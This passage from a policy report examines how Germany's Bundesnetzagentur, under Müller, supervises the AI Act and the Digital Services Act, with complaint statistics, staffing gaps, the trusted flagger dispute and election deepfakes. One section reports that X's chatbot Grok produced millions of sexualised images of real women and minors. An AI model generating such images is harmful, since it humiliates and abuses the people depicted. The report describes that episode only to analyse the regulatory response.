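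Müller does not discuss severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or help with making weapons, in any of these statements. This is partly because the AI Act addresses such risks mainly through its rules for the largest general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces. His agency still has some connection to the subject, since its tasks include supervising high-risk AI in critical infrastructure and it already regulates Germany's electricity and telecoms networks. If an AI system caused a large power cut, Müller would have to answer questions about it as both AI supervisor and network regulator.

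### Adviser and enforcer

The Bundesnetzagentur now helps companies follow the AI Act and can also fine them for breaking it. This combination comes from legislation, not from Müller. The AI Act allows only the competent authorities to set up AI regulatory sandboxes, and the KI-MIG's full name includes both market surveillance and support for innovation.

The industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) argued that a single contact point at the agency would strengthen advice, coordination and the handling of complaints. Advice is also more useful when it comes from the body that will later apply the rules. The agency benefits too, because it learns from companies' questions which rules they misunderstand and can correct common mistakes before it has to punish anyone for them.

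A company that suspects it is already breaking the law has a good reason not to describe its system to the authority that could fine it. The agency may also hesitate to act against a product after its own staff have given the developer encouraging answers. Article 57 rules out fines inside a sandbox, but the desk's users have no such protection. The agency could keep their enquiries from the staff who investigate companies. That would make it safer to ask, but the investigators would lose some of the knowledge that justifies having one agency both advise and enforce.

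In Germany, the authority that gives advice on the AI Act is often not the one that enforces it. Fetic expected more than a hundred market surveillance authorities to have tasks under the Act, whereas Spain and Poland had each named one central authority. A bank or a toy manufacturer can get an answer from the desk and later find that its own supervisor disagrees. The agency's coordination centre is supposed to prevent this, and Fetic wanted considerably more resources for it.

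How readily the agency should punish companies is also open to dispute. The appliedAI Institute for Europe recommends recognising companies' best efforts and treating fines as a last resort. Müller does not commit to this in the statements above, and in 2023 he complained that he could not impose sanctions for late post. He seems to want the power to punish companies even where he prefers to start with advice.

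Müller has not supervised the AI Act long enough to settle the matter. The original bans applied in Germany for almost 18 months before any German authority had the power to enforce them under the KI-MIG, and the agency must investigate and hear a company's side before fining it. The AI market surveillance chamber's first report to the Bundestag does not have to cover how the agency treats ordinary companies.

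## Platform supervision and the agency's staffing

The Bundesnetzagentur has supervised online platforms for two years longer than AI, so its platform work is the best guide to how it will treat companies under the AI Act. Since May 2024 it has housed Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, an office every EU country must have under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The coordinator's complaints portal opened on 14 May 2024, and by September users had sent almost 400 complaints about possible breaches, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2024).

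The DSA regulates how platforms deal with content that other laws define as illegal. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal posts, explain why they have deleted a post or blocked an account, and let users challenge these decisions.

### How the coordinator handles complaints

A platform's size and location determine which authority handles a case. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026), the German coordinator supervises services that are based in Germany or have their legal representative there. Only the European Commission checks how platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU deal with systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children. The coordinator in such a platform's home country, often Ireland, can also enforce the platform's other duties. In November 2025, for example, the Irish coordinator opened a case about how X handles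 complaints. Within Germany, the state media authorities and a federal office for children's rights handle the protection of minors, and the federal data protection commissioner enforces a few provisions.

If Instagram blocks a woman's account in Cologne without giving a proper reason, she can complain through the German portal. If the staff think the complaint has substance, they translate it into English, type it by hand into the EU's exchange system and send it to the Irish coordinator, sometimes with their own opinion. The Irish coordinator then handles it. The German office can't make Meta restore the account. It also doesn't get illegal posts taken down, and on the complaint form it tells users to report those to the platform.

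In April, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that most complaints in 2025 were about poor explanations for deletions and blocked accounts, platforms' decisions to remove content or leave it up, and awkward reporting systems. Some of the 2024 figures come from the Bundesnetzagentur's *Digital Services Coordinator publishes 2024 activity report* (2025).

| | 2024 (from May) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
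| DSA complaints through the portal | 824 | 2,033 |
| Complaints forwarded to other EU countries | 87 | 255 |
| New proceedings against companies | 4 | 26 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 |

Germany sent 255 complaints abroad in 2025, 237 of them to Ireland. The number sent to Ireland is surprisingly low, at fewer than one in eight of all complaints. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (June 2026), most complaints concern very large platforms based in Ireland and are sent there for that reason. The report doesn't explain the gap, which could come from weak complaints or a backlog.

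The German proceedings mostly concern everyday failings, such as a poor reporting system or a marketplace that can't trace its traders. The coordinator first asks the company for information and describes the suspected breach. Many companies then fix the problem. By June 2026, 14 of the 42 cases opened had been closed, most of them in this way. If a company doesn't fix the problem, the coordinator must formally find a breach and ask for a remedy before it can order one. eBay received a request for information on 5 January 2026, and the staff were still evaluating its reply in June.

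The coordinator can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In June it was preparing hearings on possible fines for four providers that had not registered for the Commission's database of moderation decisions. It had written to more than 100 companies about the duty to register, and over two thirds had done so.

This is an easy way to correct companies that don't know the rules or haven't yet followed them, but it doesn't show how the agency would deal with a large company that refuses. The Commission has had to deal with such companies, and fined X €120 million in December 2025 and the marketplace Temu €200 million in 2026.

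### Müller's part in the work

Müller at first led the coordinator's office as acting head. Johannes Heidelberger took over in mid-2025 and now speaks for it. Müller still runs the agency that provides the coordinator's office with staff, premises and IT.

By law the coordinator is completely independent and may neither seek nor accept instructions on its specialist work. No ministry reviews its decisions. The federal government therefore ruled out evaluating the coordinator's work, leaving oversight to parliament and the federal audit office. The government explained this to the AfD parliamentary group in *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026).

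In the same reply, the government said the digital ministry oversees the agency's digital work in general, but noted that the AI market surveillance chamber has special independence. Müller therefore appears to have less formal protection from political instructions in ordinary AI cases than Heidelberger has in platform cases.

### Election fakes and Grok

Manipulated images and videos were a concern before the federal election of 23 February 2025. That January, according to BMI (2025), the federal interior ministry discussed with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X how users could recognise deepfakes and other AI-generated content.

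Müller's agency held its own round table with the platforms on 24 January. Müller said he took them "at their word" that they would implement the DSA, according to heise online's *Bundestag election*. He also promised to report any breaches to the Commission. His examples in the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) statement were illegal content that stays online and accounts that platforms block unfairly, not AI fakes.

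A week later the agency, the Commission and the platforms rehearsed their response in a "stress test". Müller then called the agency "well prepared", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* (2025). His staff also met separately with X, TikTok, Google, Meta and Microsoft, twice each before the vote.

A fake video of a candidate is a hard case for this system because it can be misleading but legal, and the DSA does not require platforms to delete legal content. The largest platforms must assess and limit the risk that such videos pose to elections, and the DSA lists visible marking as one way to do so. Only the Commission can enforce that duty, and the AI Act's labelling rules did not yet apply, so the agency could prepare mostly by knowing whom to contact.

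A year later, users of X were getting its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images from photos of real women and minors. Verfassungsblog's *Bildbasiert aber unsichtbar* (2026) cites estimates of about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. TechCentral (2026) reported that Wolfram Weimer, the German media minister, urged the Commission to take legal action. On 26 January the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The German coordinator collected information from organisations in Germany and sent it to Brussels.

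The AI Act's labelling duties and its ban on systems that make such images were not yet in force at the time, but both are now. The following duties apply to a sexualised deepfake made with Grok and posted on X today.

| Duty | Law | Who must comply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to the platform | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | X | Commission |
| Provide a way to report the image | DSA, Article 16 | X | Irish coordinator or Commission |
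| Mark the image as AI-made in a machine-readable way | AI Act, Article 50 | Grok's provider | Commission |
| Build in reasonable safeguards against such images | AI Act, Article 5 | Grok's provider | Commission |
| Tell viewers that the image is a deepfake | AI Act, Article 50 | A business or public body that used Grok to make it | In Germany, usually the Bundesnetzagentur |

The Bundesnetzagentur appears only in the last row, and even there the KI-MIG makes exceptions, such as the one for media companies. Private individuals are exempt from that duty, although they probably make most of these images. Individuals can face criminal charges, but the Verfassungsblog author, herself a victim of such images, wrote in January 2026 that German sexual offences law usually did not cover pornographic deepfakes.

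Labels would not help victims of sexualised deepfakes much, since the images humiliate them even if everyone knows they are fake. The duty to build in safeguards matters more to them. Labels are more useful against election fakes, where the harm depends on people believing what they see.

In January, Lina Ehrig of the consumer group vzbv told the coordinator's expert advisory board that delaying the labelling of deepfakes would be unacceptable for those affected, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026). This board is separate from the politicians' board that proposed Müller's second term. EU lawmakers eventually delayed the marking duty only for older generative systems.

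### Whether the DSA covers chatbots

The DSA applies to Grok because the chatbot is part of X. It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot with its own app or website. The DSA regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store what other people provide, while a chatbot composes its own answers. But a chatbot that searches the web does much the same job as a search engine, which the DSA does cover.

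In June 2026 the advisory board added stand-alone chatbots to its work programme, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 8. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026). The coordinator offered to write an overview of how the law applies to different types of existing services. It is also considering a study of technology trends that would examine AI systematically.

If the DSA does not apply to a chatbot, its users have no right under that law to a reporting channel or to reasons when the company blocks their account, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Tobias Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, warned at the January meeting that as platforms use more AI, changes to the AI Act could make the DSA's risk duties for the largest platforms less important.

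### The trusted flagger dispute

Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations certified as trusted flaggers. On 1 October 2024 the agency certified the reporting centre REspect! as the first trusted flagger in Germany. In the agency's announcement, Müller said that platforms could now remove illegal content, hate and fake news very quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles.

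Much hateful or false speech is legal in Germany, and critics accused the agency of enlisting a private organisation for state censorship. The agency later changed the text to refer to illegal hate and illegal fake news. Müller's original wording described a power that the DSA does not give anyone, so he is partly to blame for the dispute.

The critics' legal case is weaker, because a trusted flagger cannot delete anything. The platform decides whether to remove the content, and the DSA does not presume that the report is correct. Users who disagree with a deletion can go to court or to one of two dispute settlement bodies that the coordinator has certified. Heidelberger told the advisory board in June 2026 that trusted flaggers account for a vanishingly small share of all reports.

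The organisations approved by the regulator could be influential despite their small numbers, because a platform may find it safer to delete a borderline post when one of them has reported it. By June 2026 the coordinator had received 37 applications, approved four and rejected 17, and one unsuccessful applicant was suing. The coordinator requires applicants to prove legal expertise and is wary of companies that only want to protect their own rights.

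The other three approved organisations are an online retail association, vzbv and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. vzbv, Müller's former employer, also has a seat on the coordinator's advisory board, and one of HateAid's managing directors was the board's deputy chair until around the end of 2025. The board only advises, but these overlaps make it easier to portray the system as a closed circle.

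The dispute became international on 23 December 2025, when the US government barred HateAid's two managing directors from entering the country. The coordinator declared its solidarity with them and rejected the implication that its certifications were politically unfair. A Commission official told the board that she had not seen such an intense debate about trusted flaggers in any other member state.

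### Posts on paper and in practice

When the government drafted the German law on the DSA, it estimated that the coordinator would need about 71 specialist posts, plus 21 for central functions such as IT and personnel. The agency received 15 new posts and took 33 from the Federal Office of Justice, which had worked on an older law against online hate. Ten of these had no funding in 2025, and the coordinator lost almost four more to general cuts and to other parts of the agency. That left 34, of which 30 were filled at the end of the year. Even if the ten unfunded posts receive money in 2026 as planned, the coordinator would have less than two thirds of the 71 specialist posts.

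The AI Act adds to this need. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) estimated that the agency needed 33.2 specialist posts for AI and another 9.8 for central functions. It put one-off costs at €3 million and running costs at €6.3 million a year, mainly for IT, the regulatory sandbox and a link to the EU database. The bill did not create the posts, and the government left the details to later budget negotiations.

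At the start of 2026, before the agency had any formal AI tasks, the equivalent of 34 full-time staff, out of about 3,000 at the agency, worked on DSA and AI Act supervision combined. The two estimates add up to more than 100 specialists.

On 26 August, Moraht (2026) reported for the news service Tagesspiegel Background that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on services and platforms. Her article, *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors"), called the gap between staff and calculated need huge. By then the agency had also become the main supervisor for the EU's Data Act, and it was about to take on the rules on political advertising.

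In February, the AfD had asked whether tighter funding would weaken digital supervision. The government replied that the agency would remain effective by setting clear priorities, streamlining its procedures and using AI. In June, a member of the advisory board asked whether the staffing situation had eased, since fewer complaints had arrived than forecast. Heidelberger said it had not, because each complaint took much more work than expected and about 2,600 further submissions had come in by other routes. He hoped that a new IT tool would help.

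Such tools are themselves vulnerable to a shortage of money. In 2025 the government had only a provisional budget for nine months, and the coordinator had to postpone several projects for which it needed money for IT, training and conferences, among other things. Its staff were still copying complaints into the EU system by hand.

Answering questions is unlikely to be the agency's main burden in AI supervision. The AI Service Desk's pages had more than 50,000 views between July 2025 and January 2026, but the agency received only about 90 enquiries through it, 55 of them from companies or public authorities. Once the high-risk rules apply, applications for real-world tests will be more urgent than complaints because they have a 30-day limit.

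Checks that nobody has asked for would probably suffer first. This would matter most for the labelling rules, because someone who mistakes an unlabelled AI image for a real photograph has no reason to complain.
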